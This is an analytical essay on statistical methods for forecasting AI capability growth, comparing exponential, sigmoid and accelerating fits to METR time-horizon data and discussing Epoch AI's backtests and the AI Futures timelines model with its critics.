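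Forecasters care most about recent breaks, which are the hardest to detect. A straight line fitted through a bend leaves residuals, and the sum of their squares measures how easy the bend is to detect. This sum is 21 times smaller when the slope changes nine-tenths of the way through the series than when the same change comes halfway. A new acceleration can therefore double the pace of progress for some time before a test can distinguish it from noise.

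### Epoch AI's test on later data

Epoch AI's April 2026 report compares trend shapes by how well they predict later systems, so the test doesn't require a correct penalty for searching among them. For each of four measures, Epoch AI fitted eight shapes to the systems released up to a cutoff date and predicted the later ones. It then added the next observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch AI chose in advance.

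The eight shapes include all those in the table above except the saturating curve. For the broken line, Epoch AI used software to search for the date of the break, and used BIC to choose between keeping the break and fitting a single straight line. For the two separate lines, it divided the systems into reasoning systems and others instead of searching for a date.

Fitting one line to reasoning systems and another to non-reasoning systems predicted best on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's horizons and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning systems started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine an exact growth rate. The evidence for acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sudden break.

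The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted it best. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may explain why it shows no speed-up, but the benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning systems. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

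Epoch AI checked the results by removing single observations, or blocks of days, to see whether a different shape would perform best. It also prepared the data in four forms, including one with only record-setting systems and one with a value for every day, and the conclusions held across all four.

The daily series are a poor basis for choosing a break by BIC, though. Suppose 15 releases over two years become 730 daily values. With 15 points, the broken line must reduce the residual variance by a factor of 1.43 to be preferred. With 730, it needs a factor of only 1.02, although the number of systems is the same. This problem affects Epoch AI's broken line, but Epoch AI's main conclusion is based on prediction errors.

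The prediction test also has limits. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons and June 2024 for the index, before any reasoning system existed, so nobody could have fitted a separate line for such systems. Epoch AI does not explain how it scored that shape in the earliest windows. Dividing the systems this way also relies on hindsight, because researchers knew by 2026 that the reasoning systems had done well. Curves whose dates for a distant milestone differ by 31 months can still give similar predictions for the next six months.

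### The 16-hour ceiling and the newest readings

Recent horizons should be the most useful for choosing between trend shapes, because the curves diverge beyond the older data. METR's January 2026 suite could not measure these horizons reliably for long. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and at a doubling time of 89 to 131 days, the frontier would pass 16 hours within two months.

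If a test can show only that a model's time horizon exceeds 16 hours, the result is evidence against curves that predicted less. It can't distinguish a curve that predicted 20 hours from one that predicted 60, and so can't distinguish exponential from faster-than-exponential growth. Treating the 16 hours as an exact measurement would be worse, because the trend would then seem to level off at the limit of the test suite.

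Estimates from METR's existing data therefore changed little during the spring. Poleg's dashboard *Old/New* uses figures from METR's results file and includes systems up to April 2026. It gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole record and 129 days since 2023.

In November, METR replaced the chart with results from a suite that includes much longer tasks. The full title of the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

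This gives a rough test of the three start dates. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a little over nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the trend since 2019 predicts a horizon of about 14 hours, the trend since 2023 about 24 hours, and the trend since 2024 about 49 hours. A 40-hour working week is closest to the prediction from the trend since 2024. The comparison involves one system, a second-hand figure and two suites, but it counts against the trend since 2019, whose prediction would have to be too low by a factor of almost three.

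The doubling time of 3.6 months is weaker evidence about acceleration since 2024. It is about 110 days, which lies between METR's January figures for systems since 2023 and since 2024. Newsroom America describes the new results as a continuing exponential for some capabilities, with weaker performance on tasks that require judgment. Changing the task suite in January alone moved the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, so small differences in doubling time between suites cannot show that growth has become faster or slower.

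Epoch AI's newest estimate also suggests a steady pace. Epoch AI finds that its index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15 points a year since April 2024.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and found signs of a second break, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3–3 to allow for other uncertainties.

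The two findings can both be true, because METR's estimate includes systems that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the released systems alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, but that this reading no longer holds once the internal systems are added. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

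Outsiders cannot check this, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the analysts chose October 2025 because the series appeared to bend there, the interval around 1.9 is also too narrow, because it does not account for their search for a breakpoint.

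A trend that has broken once can break again in either direction. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post about the January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The doubling time reported in November shows no such slowdown, but none of these tests could yet detect one that began in the autumn of 2026.

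## Sigmoid fits and the choice of error scale

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a slowdown might already have begun. They fitted METR's time horizons with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, and dated its steepest point to 6 June 2025. The sigmoid has one more free parameter than METR's exponential, and on their figures its AIC is much lower. Yet Anthropic had already released a system whose measured horizon was above the fitted ceiling. The ceiling was too low because the noise model was wrong, and AIC's penalty for the extra parameter could not correct that.

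### The sigmoid and its rivals

The curve is

h = γ·σ(δ₁·date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets the steepness and δ₂ the position in time. Ge and colleagues fitted it to 15 state-of-the-art systems, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), using METR's horizons from the old suite of 170 tasks. They chose the three parameters that minimised the squared error in minutes. The fitted curve reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2025, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month than the month before.

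They also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. The estimated inflection dates are 21 November 2024 for base ability, about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. For comparison, they replaced the two sigmoids with exponentials and with splines. The table gives each version's mean squared error and number of parameters, counting only those that affect the trend independently.

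| Curve | Free parameters in the trend | Fitted to | Mean squared error (minutes²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 3 | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 |
| Two-component sigmoid | 6 | Task results | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 2 | Log horizons | 339.93 |
| Two-component spline | 12 | Task results | 511.80 |
| Two-component exponential | 4 | Task results | 2,874.67 |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of the problems with this comparison. They calculated every error on the systems used for fitting, because there were too few to hold any out. They call the comparison unfair because their models have more parameters than METR's and the fits minimise different quantities. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than to establish a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

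The two-component exponential has the worst score in the table, which shows how much the different fitting targets matter. It includes METR's exponential as a special case, with the reasoning boost set to zero, so if both had been fitted by squared error in minutes, its error could not have been higher than that of METR's exponential. It is more than eight times as high.

### What AIC makes of the table

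With Gaussian noise and 15 systems, AIC is 15 ln(MSE) + 2k, where MSE is the mean squared error and k is the number of fitted parameters, including the noise variance. Lower values are better. The sigmoid's AIC is 15 ln(27.37) + 8, or about 58, and the exponential's is 15 ln(339.93) + 6, or about 93, a difference of 36 points before rounding. AICc penalizes the extra parameter more heavily, but the sigmoid's score is still lower by 34 points.

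The better fit improves the score by 38 points, while the penalty for the additional parameter is only 2 points under AIC and 4 under AICc. A lead this large would normally be decisive, but the formula relies on two assumptions that do not hold here: that the errors have the same variance in minutes for every system, and that each curve is the best of its kind given equal variance.

### Errors in minutes and errors in per cent

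Suppose a curve overestimates the horizons of two systems by 20%. If the true horizons are 4 minutes and 160 minutes, the errors are 0.8 minutes and 32 minutes. They add 0.64 and 1,024 to the sum of squares, so the second error adds 1,600 times as much as the first. On the log scale, both errors are ln 1.2, or about 0.18, and each adds about 0.03.

If a curve missed all 15 horizons by 20%, the four newest systems would account for about nine-tenths of the squared error in minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone for about two-fifths. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few systems. On the log scale, each system would contribute one-fifteenth of the squared error.

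METR's uncertainty intervals show that the noise is more uniform on a log scale than in minutes. On the old suite, METR gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 5.4 minutes, with an interval from 2.5 to 10.3, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 173 minutes, with an interval from 81 to 411. Both intervals extend by a factor of roughly two in each direction, but the second is about 40 times as wide in minutes. METR describes a factor of about two as typical of its past measurements and says the uncertainty is greater for current systems.

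The sigmoid's mean squared error implies noise with a standard deviation of 5.2 minutes for every system. GPT-2's horizon is two seconds, so with this much noise its measured horizon would be negative almost half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, it would mean METR had measured the horizon to within about 10 minutes. METR's errors are partly shared across systems, so comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, but they are not precise to within 10 minutes at that horizon.

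### The same horizons under both noise models

Ten of the 15 systems are enough to separate the effect of the noise model from the effect of the curve. These are GPT-2, two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table shows the results of fitting both curves to these systems' horizons on the old suite.

| Curve | Fitted by squared error in | Noise assumed in the score | Mean squared error (minutes²) | AIC |
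|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Log horizon | Equal in minutes | 307 | 63 |
| Exponential | Minutes | Equal in minutes | 87 | 51 |
| Sigmoid | Minutes | Equal in minutes | 38 | 44 |
| Exponential | Log horizon | Equal in percentage terms | 307 | 43 |

If we repeat the original comparison, with the exponential fitted on the log scale and scored in minutes, the sigmoid leads by 19 points. Refitting the exponential in minutes reduces the lead to 6 points, so about two-thirds of the lead came from fitting the two curves on different scales.

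The rest depends on the noise model. AIC can compare noise models if both give probabilities for the same quantity. Dividing a Gaussian density for ln h by h gives a density for h in minutes and adds 2Σ ln h to the score. After this conversion, the exponential fitted on the log scale scores 43, slightly better than the sigmoid. Its predictions and errors in minutes are the same as when it scored 63, so changing the assumed noise alone lowers the score by 20 points, compared with the 2 points added by a free parameter.

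Measuring error in squared minutes also hides very large errors for early systems. A sigmoid with Ge and colleagues' inflection date, a ceiling of 210 minutes and an early doubling time of 83 days passes within 12 minutes of all ten horizons. But it gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a ten-thousandth of a second, more than 30,000 times too short. That error adds about 0.001 to the sum of squares in minutes but about 109 on the log scale. An exponential that missed all 15 systems by a factor of 1.4 would add only 1.7 in total on the log scale.

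### The exponential as a sigmoid without a ceiling

The two curves have a simple relation. If A = γ·e^(δ₂), the sigmoid can be rewritten as

h = A·e^(δ₁·date) · (1 − h/γ)

The first part is an ordinary exponential, and the factor in brackets is the shortfall caused by the ceiling. If we raise γ while holding A fixed, the shortfall disappears, so the exponential is the limiting case of the sigmoid as the ceiling goes to infinity. On a common error scale, we are comparing an exponential with two free parameters to a sigmoid with three.

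On the log scale, the third parameter does not improve the fit to the ten systems. A straight line through their log horizons passes below the two oldest and the four newest, and above the four in between. The data therefore bend upwards, which the logarithm of a sigmoid cannot do. No curve with a steadily falling growth rate fits these ten log horizons better than the straight line, so the best sigmoid is the one with an infinite ceiling. The exponential's AIC is therefore lower by 2 points, and its AICc by 6. Epoch AI also found acceleration in log horizons, although its comparison did not include a curve with a ceiling.

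Nguyen and Fithian found a flat region between 2 and 30 minutes, so a bend in log horizons could reflect the tasks rather than the pace of research. This weakens the log scale as a measure of progress, but it does not affect the case for a log error scale, which rests on the size of the measurement errors. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the observed exponential growth.

### Why early data leave the ceiling open

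The factor 1 − h/γ also shows how close the frontier must come to a ceiling before measurements can reveal it. At a tenth of the ceiling, a system is only 10% below the exponential, and at the inflection point, where h is half of γ, the sigmoid is just one doubling behind. The ten horizons typically differ from their straight line by a factor of 1.4, or about 28% for those below it. The shortfall exceeds this scatter only once the frontier has passed roughly a quarter of the ceiling. The exponential then reaches half the ceiling in little more than one doubling time, and few frontier systems appear in that time.

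Other fields have the same difficulty. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) simulates logistic growth of a population and estimates its ceiling from observations at early and middle times. The confidence region is extremely wide, even though the simulated population follows a logistic curve.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) warns that if early data hold little information about a ceiling, choosing a formula that has one produces only "spurious certainty". Its example is the spread of a new technology. The first buyers are innovators and early adopters, but the ceiling depends on later groups who may behave quite differently, so early sales may contain no information about it. Forecasters of AI progress have a similar problem, because the ceiling may depend on systems trained by methods that nobody has yet invented.

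Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, explains that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make the bias worse. It cites the view that estimates of the final level can't be trusted before the midpoint. It advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling, which most often comes from giving recent points more weight. Squared error in minutes already gives the newest systems most of the weight, but Ge and colleagues' ceiling was still too low.

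The ceiling is poorly determined even if we accept minutes as the error scale. For the ten systems, the best sigmoid levels off near 240 minutes and inflects in early July 2025. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 340 minutes and an inflection in early November raises the squared error by only a quarter, which noise could easily explain. Task-level data do not help much either, since in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* a saturating curve fitted about as well as curves without a ceiling.

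### The systems above the ceiling

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the forecast maximum horizon is twice the curve's value on the inflection date. The fitted curve passes close to o3, released seven weeks before the inflection with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released five weeks after it with a horizon of 109 minutes. The curve's value at the inflection, on 6 June 2025, is therefore about 100 minutes, and its ceiling is about 200 minutes.

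Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within days of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last system in the fit. METR measured Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes on the same suite and cited that figure in January 2026, before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was 173 minutes, and no smooth curve can pass close to both values in the same week. Adding Opus 4.5 would have raised the sigmoid's mean squared error from 27 to about 400, more than the 340 in the table for METR's exponential. The two horizons differ by a factor of 1.7, which on the log scale is an unremarkable gap for measurements this uncertain.

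The Opus 4.5 result alone did not refute the ceiling, because METR's interval for the model's horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Results for the next systems were much harder to reconcile with the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more.

METR measured both on its new suite, so part of the gap could come from the change of tasks. Among the systems METR measured on both suites, GPT-5 had the largest increase, 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives a little over five hours. The lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6 described earlier, 6.8 hours, is still higher than that.

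These results refute the fitted sigmoid, but they do not support the competing exponential. Extending the straight line through the ten log horizons to early February 2026 gives about 3.2 hours, and the sigmoid with a ceiling of 210 minutes gives 3.1, so the two curves had not yet separated. Opus 4.6 was far above both because the frontier had moved faster than either curve predicted.

### What remains of the case for a plateau

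A later plateau is still possible and would be hard to see in the data beforehand. If the frontier is at 40 hours and seems to be within 28% of the trend, the ceiling could be as low as about 140 hours, which is less than a working month. If horizons kept doubling every four months until the ceiling began to matter, growth would slow visibly within a year.

In their better argument for a plateau, Ge and colleagues prove that if capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own sigmoid, it grows exponentially at first and stops growing after the last inflection. In between, the growth rate falls each time one of the technologies matures. They suggest that base models matured and reasoning then drove further growth, so continued exponential growth requires another breakthrough of similar size. They leave the question of whether one will come to people with knowledge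 of the field.

This account is plausible, but the horizons up to November 2025 do not favour it over steady growth. With a fixed set of technologies, log horizons should bend downwards, but they bent upwards. The model can explain an upward bend by adding reasoning as a new component in 2024, but then it can explain any later acceleration by adding another. Its forecast depends on no further component arriving. The two-component sigmoid also stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so the spring 2026 results exceeded its forecast too.

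The later version of the paper dropped the question from its title and is now called *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has already passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

The best-known reply, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, lists the fit first among wrongly predicted slowdowns, before forecasts of solar power and birth rates. The post accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects to assuming that this happens at the moment of the analysis. For someone who doesn't know what drives a trend, it recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. In the post's version, a trend that has lasted T years continues for at least t more with probability T/(T + t). If the AI trend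 is dated from 2019, it has lasted seven years and has a 22% chance of ending within the next two.

The rule has no fitted parameters, but its result depends on the start date, as METR's doubling times do. If the current trend began with the acceleration of early 2024, it was about two years old when the post appeared, and the rule implies about a 50% chance that it would end within two more years. The rule also doesn't indicate the direction of the change, which could be another acceleration.

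## How much flexibility to allow a forecast

Lindy's law ignores the shape of the trend, while a curve with as many parameters as data points reproduces every fluctuation in the data. A forecaster has to choose something in between, and the best choice depends partly on how far ahead the forecast extends.

### Why distance matters

Suppose 15 AI systems came out at three-month intervals, and their log horizons scatter around a smooth trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Adding a quadratic term lets the growth rate change steadily, but 15 points determine that change imprecisely, and the resulting error grows roughly with the square of how far ahead the forecast extends. A straight line avoids this error but will be wrong if the growth rate changes. The last column shows how far the line falls below the actual trend if growth rises from two doublings a year to three just after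 the last system.

| Distance ahead | Typical error from estimating the curvature | Error from missing the bend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.35 doublings | 0.25 doublings |
| 21 months | 1.4 | 1.75 |
| 3.5 years | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 7 years | 9.4 | 7 |

No curve fitted to the 15 results could have captured a bend that began after them. Extra parameters improve a distant forecast only if the curvature already in the data continues that far. If it continued indefinitely, the choice of how many parameters to use would not depend on how far ahead the forecast extends.

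If acceleration is temporary, a quadratic can eventually forecast worse than a straight line. Suppose we know that horizons are growing by three doublings a year and that this rate is rising by one doubling a year. A quadratic extends the acceleration indefinitely, while a straight line keeps the rate at three. If the acceleration in fact stops after a year, the quadratic is closer to the truth for forecasts up to 3.4 years ahead, and the straight line is closer after that. At five years, the line is 4.5 doublings too low and the quadratic is 8 too high. Errors in estimating the curvature would make the straight line the better forecast sooner.

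The main reason to allow less curvature in a longer forecast is doubt about whether the curvature will last. Business forecasters often handle the same doubt about a trend by damping it, which means carrying it forward at nearly full strength for the next few periods and then letting it fade. A forecaster could damp the curvature of an AI trend in the same way, so that growth settles at a steady rate.

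### Keeping to the simplest curve

Some forecasters would use the simplest method unless they had strong evidence for another. Most of the evidence for this preference comes from outside AI. In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers, on subjects from sales to elections. In 84% of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average, though Green and Armstrong call this estimate crude.

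These results apply only indirectly to free parameters, because Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, and they explicitly leave the number of variables out of the definition. One of their simple methods predicts US presidential elections from 27 variables, all given equal weight instead of weights fitted to past elections. Its errors were 29% smaller than those of the best of the nine regression models that supplied the variables. This result is an argument for estimating fewer numbers from the data, not for using less information.

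The Makridakis competitions compare forecasting methods by scoring their predictions of later values in large collections of time series. Green and Armstrong calculate that in the first competition, published in 1982 and covering 1,001 series, the two simplest suitable methods had errors 34% smaller on average than the more complex ones. The advantage was 27% in the second competition and only about 1% in the third, published in 2000. Green and Armstrong suggest that entrants had by then learned to build on the simple methods.

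Complex methods have done better since. The fourth competition, in 2018, used 100,000 series. The winner, Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and his errors were nearly 10% smaller than those of a simple average of standard methods. Entries that relied on machine learning alone did worse than that average. In the fifth competition, in 2020, entrants forecast more than 42,000 series of Walmart sales. The leading entries used large ensembles of decision trees, and the winner beat the best standard method by more than 20%.

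Smyl's network had far more parameters than exponential smoothing, but he shared its weights across many series and refitted only a few smoothing parameters to each. The decision trees also learned from many products at once. Forecasters of AI capabilities have a handful of related series with one or two dozen points each, which is much closer to the conditions in which simple methods won. Even there, a simple method is only a default. *Is there a golden rule?* (2015) comments on a related proposal that forecasters should always be conservative. It accepts the advice for the average case but objects to applying it automatically, because no extrapolation method suits every problem.

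### Letting held-out error decide

A forecaster can also choose a curve by rolling-origin backtesting, which Epoch AI used to compare eight trend shapes. The forecaster fits each curve to results up to a cutoff date, scores its predictions of the next results, then moves the cutoff forward and repeats. Unlike ordinary cross-validation, this never uses later systems to predict earlier ones.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores. The researchers sorted 38 language models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They did this for six benchmarks and scored only the predictions for frontier systems.

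Each method starts from either the release date or the computing power used in training. Some methods predict the benchmark score directly with an S-curve. The others first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. One such measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two systems' answers. The other is PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between systems. The table gives the typical error, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

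| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The two-step routes have four parameters and the direct ones two. But feeding a straight line into an S-curve gives another S-curve, with one position and one steepness, so both routes from the release date can produce exactly the same curves. The success of the best method, which takes two steps, is therefore not evidence that extra flexibility improves forecasts. The two routes are fitted to different data, because the direct method uses only frontier systems, while the second step of the longer route uses all systems. AIC would penalise the longer route for two parameters that add no flexibility.

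The backtest covers much shorter periods than the forecasts it supports. Some of its test windows lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods. In February 2025, they predicted that the best systems would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by January 2026. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was roughly six points too high, which is within the method's error in the backtest. They were far less certain about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Even with the shape of the curve fixed, their 95% interval for the date when AI systems match human experts on it ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

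There is little data for backtesting longer forecasts. METR's record begins in February 2019. If we use the first year for fitting, the remaining data allow only three non-overlapping tests of a two-year forecast and one of a five-year forecast. Overlapping tests add less information than the same number of separate tests, because one unexpected acceleration causes errors in several in a row. Held-out error is therefore a much better guide for a forecast of next year than for one of 2035.

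### Weighting several shapes

When the data are not enough to pick one curve shape, a forecaster can keep several and weight them. Akaike weights are calculated from each curve's AIC or AICc score. For each curve, the forecaster computes exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the curve's score minus the lowest score, then divides by the total across all curves so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose we fit a straight line and a quadratic to the log horizons of 12 systems, and the quadratic's residual sum of squares is smaller by a factor of 1.6. The better fit lowers the quadratic's AICc score by 12 × ln 1.6, or 5.6 points, and the penalty for the extra parameter raises it by 4.7. The quadratic therefore scores 0.9 lower, and lower is better. The line's relative likelihood is exp(−0.46), or 0.63, against 1 for the quadratic, which gives weights of 39% for the line and 61% for the quadratic. Plain AIC would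 give the quadratic 86%.

The weights apply to whole probability distributions. Suppose the line predicts a horizon of 40 hours in a year, give or take half a doubling, and the quadratic predicts 160 hours, give or take a full doubling. The chance of passing 167 hours, a working month, is almost zero under the line and 48% under the quadratic. Since the quadratic has a weight of 0.61, the combined chance is 0.61 × 48%, or 29%. The combined forecast includes the disagreement between the two shapes, which neither curve's own interval does.

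Akaike weights depend on which candidate curves the forecaster lists. If two more accelerating curves fit as well as the quadratic and make nearly the same forecast, adding them raises the combined weight on acceleration from 61% to 83% with no new evidence. A forecaster can avoid this by first dividing the weight between kinds of curve, such as steady and accelerating, and then within each kind.

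Stacking chooses the weights with which the mixture would have best predicted the held-out results. Suppose the line gives probability densities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to four held-out results, and the quadratic gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. The densities multiply to 0.0072 for the line and 0.0144 for the quadratic. A mixture with 71% on the quadratic reaches 0.0160, higher than either curve alone or any other mixture of the two. If this pattern continued for 20 results, weighting each curve by its total score would put 97% on the quadratic, but stacking would still put 71% on it, because the line remains better for half the results.

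For forecasting later dates, stacking on rolling-origin predictions is better than stacking on leave-one-out predictions, because leave-one-out scores mainly reward interpolation. But the stacking weights are also fitted, and four results are too few to determine them well. Equal weights avoid that problem. Green and Armstrong interpret a review of 209 studies as showing that complicated ways of combining forecasts do not reliably beat a simple average.

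### A prior on curvature

A forecaster can keep the quadratic and put a prior on its curvature instead of weighting it against a line. In the earlier example of 15 systems, the data determine the yearly change in the growth rate with a standard error of 0.25 doublings a year. If the best fit is an increase of 0.5, a Gaussian prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 halves the estimate to 0.25. The typical forecast error from curvature three and a half years ahead falls from 3.3 doublings to 2.3.

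With only seven systems at the same spacing, the standard error would be seven times as large, and the same prior would shrink an estimate of 0.5 to about 0.01. The forecast would then depend almost entirely on the prior. That is reasonable when the data contain no information about curvature, provided the forecaster justifies the prior and shows the forecast under other priors. The alternative, a best-fit quadratic for seven systems, would depend on noise.

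### The AI Futures model and its parameter d

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts that depend heavily on a curvature parameter chosen by judgement. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when an "Automated Coder" will be able to do all the coding work of a leading AI company. The model extrapolates METR's 80% horizon to the length that the forecasters think such a system needs. The horizon depends on effective compute (computing power adjusted for software improvements), and the model accounts for limits on chips and staff and for AI speeding up research.

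Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as much effective compute as the one before. At d = 1 every doubling takes the same amount, and at d = 0.9 each takes 10% less than the last. If d is below 1, effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes t months, then the doubling times add up to t/(1 − d) months, after which the horizon is infinite. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

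| d | Doublings after one year | After two years | After three years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | Never |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 11.7 | 80 months |
| 0.92 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 50 months |
| 0.90 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 21.9 | 40 months |

After one year, the horizon at d = 0.92 is only about 20% longer than at d = 1, a difference well within METR's measurement error. After three years it is nearly 80 times as long, so the forecasts are sensitive to d. A commentator who tried different settings on the model's website found that raising d from 0.92 to 1 moved the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that a pure exponential delayed his date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent pace, the exponential gave 2030.

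Many of the model's other parameters matter less. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified version with eight parameters, in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. At the time, forecaster Eli Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was early 2032. The two forecasts agree only roughly, because they are for different milestones.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) gives two reasons for a d below 1. The first is that horizons are measured in human time, so an AI system that outperforms humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such a system can be reached with a finite amount of effective compute, the doublings must eventually get easier. The second is that skills such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes should carry over between long tasks. Going from one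 minute to two depends largely on specialised knowledge, but going from 1,000 years to 2,000 would depend on these general skills, which an AI system could acquire all at once.

The argument from infinite horizons supports a bend at some point but does not show when. It is equally consistent with a trend that has d = 1 up to a horizon of a month and a much lower d afterwards. Lifland's own estimates suggest that a constant d makes the trend accelerate too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He judged how hard doublings would be at different lengths without looking at what his answers implied for the formula. The team tried other formulas but found none that was as simple and fitted these judgements better. Its median for d is 0.92, partly because a value such as 0.7 matches past horizons poorly.

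The commentator who tested the settings also disputes the premise. If an AI system has some small chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step, its success rate must fall towards zero as tasks get longer, however capable it is, so its horizon stays finite. METR's suite mixes tasks that are long because they are hard with tasks that are long because they have many steps. The team considers a finite horizon possible but less likely. No horizon measured so far can settle this, so a broad prior on d that includes 1 makes sense, with forecasts for different values of d published side by side.

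### titotal's criticism and the reply

The original *AI 2027* model of April 2025 gave 45% weight to accelerating growth, with d set at 0.9. In June, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal objected to both the model's shape and its parameters in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). According to titotal, the accelerating curve lacked good theoretical or empirical support, matched earlier results badly, and should not guide life decisions. Many curves fit past horizons but give very different forecasts, as Moss later found with a fuller statistical model.

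titotal also noticed that the date of an infinite horizon depends only on d and the current doubling time. Replacing today's horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds would hardly change the forecast. In a later exchange, titotal pointed out that with the median parameters the horizon would go from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks, too short a time for computing power, data or staff to change much.

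In its response, the team accepted that many curves fit the data and that its original case for acceleration was underdeveloped, but still concluded that 45% had been too low a weight. On the 15-nanosecond example, it replied that anyone who lowers the current horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the systems are. This is consistent, but it means that the current horizon, the doubling time and d are not separate inputs, so someone who changes only one of them on the website is testing a different theory from the team's.

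Running the model backwards exposed a coding error. The model assumed that AI assistance already sped up research 1.1-fold and would speed it up 8.5-fold by the time of a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. The error made the speed-up halfway between the two 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87, and produced values below 1 for past years, as if AI had slowed research down. Correcting it moved the median by about nine months. Corrections prompted by two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, together with a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of reaching that milestone by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

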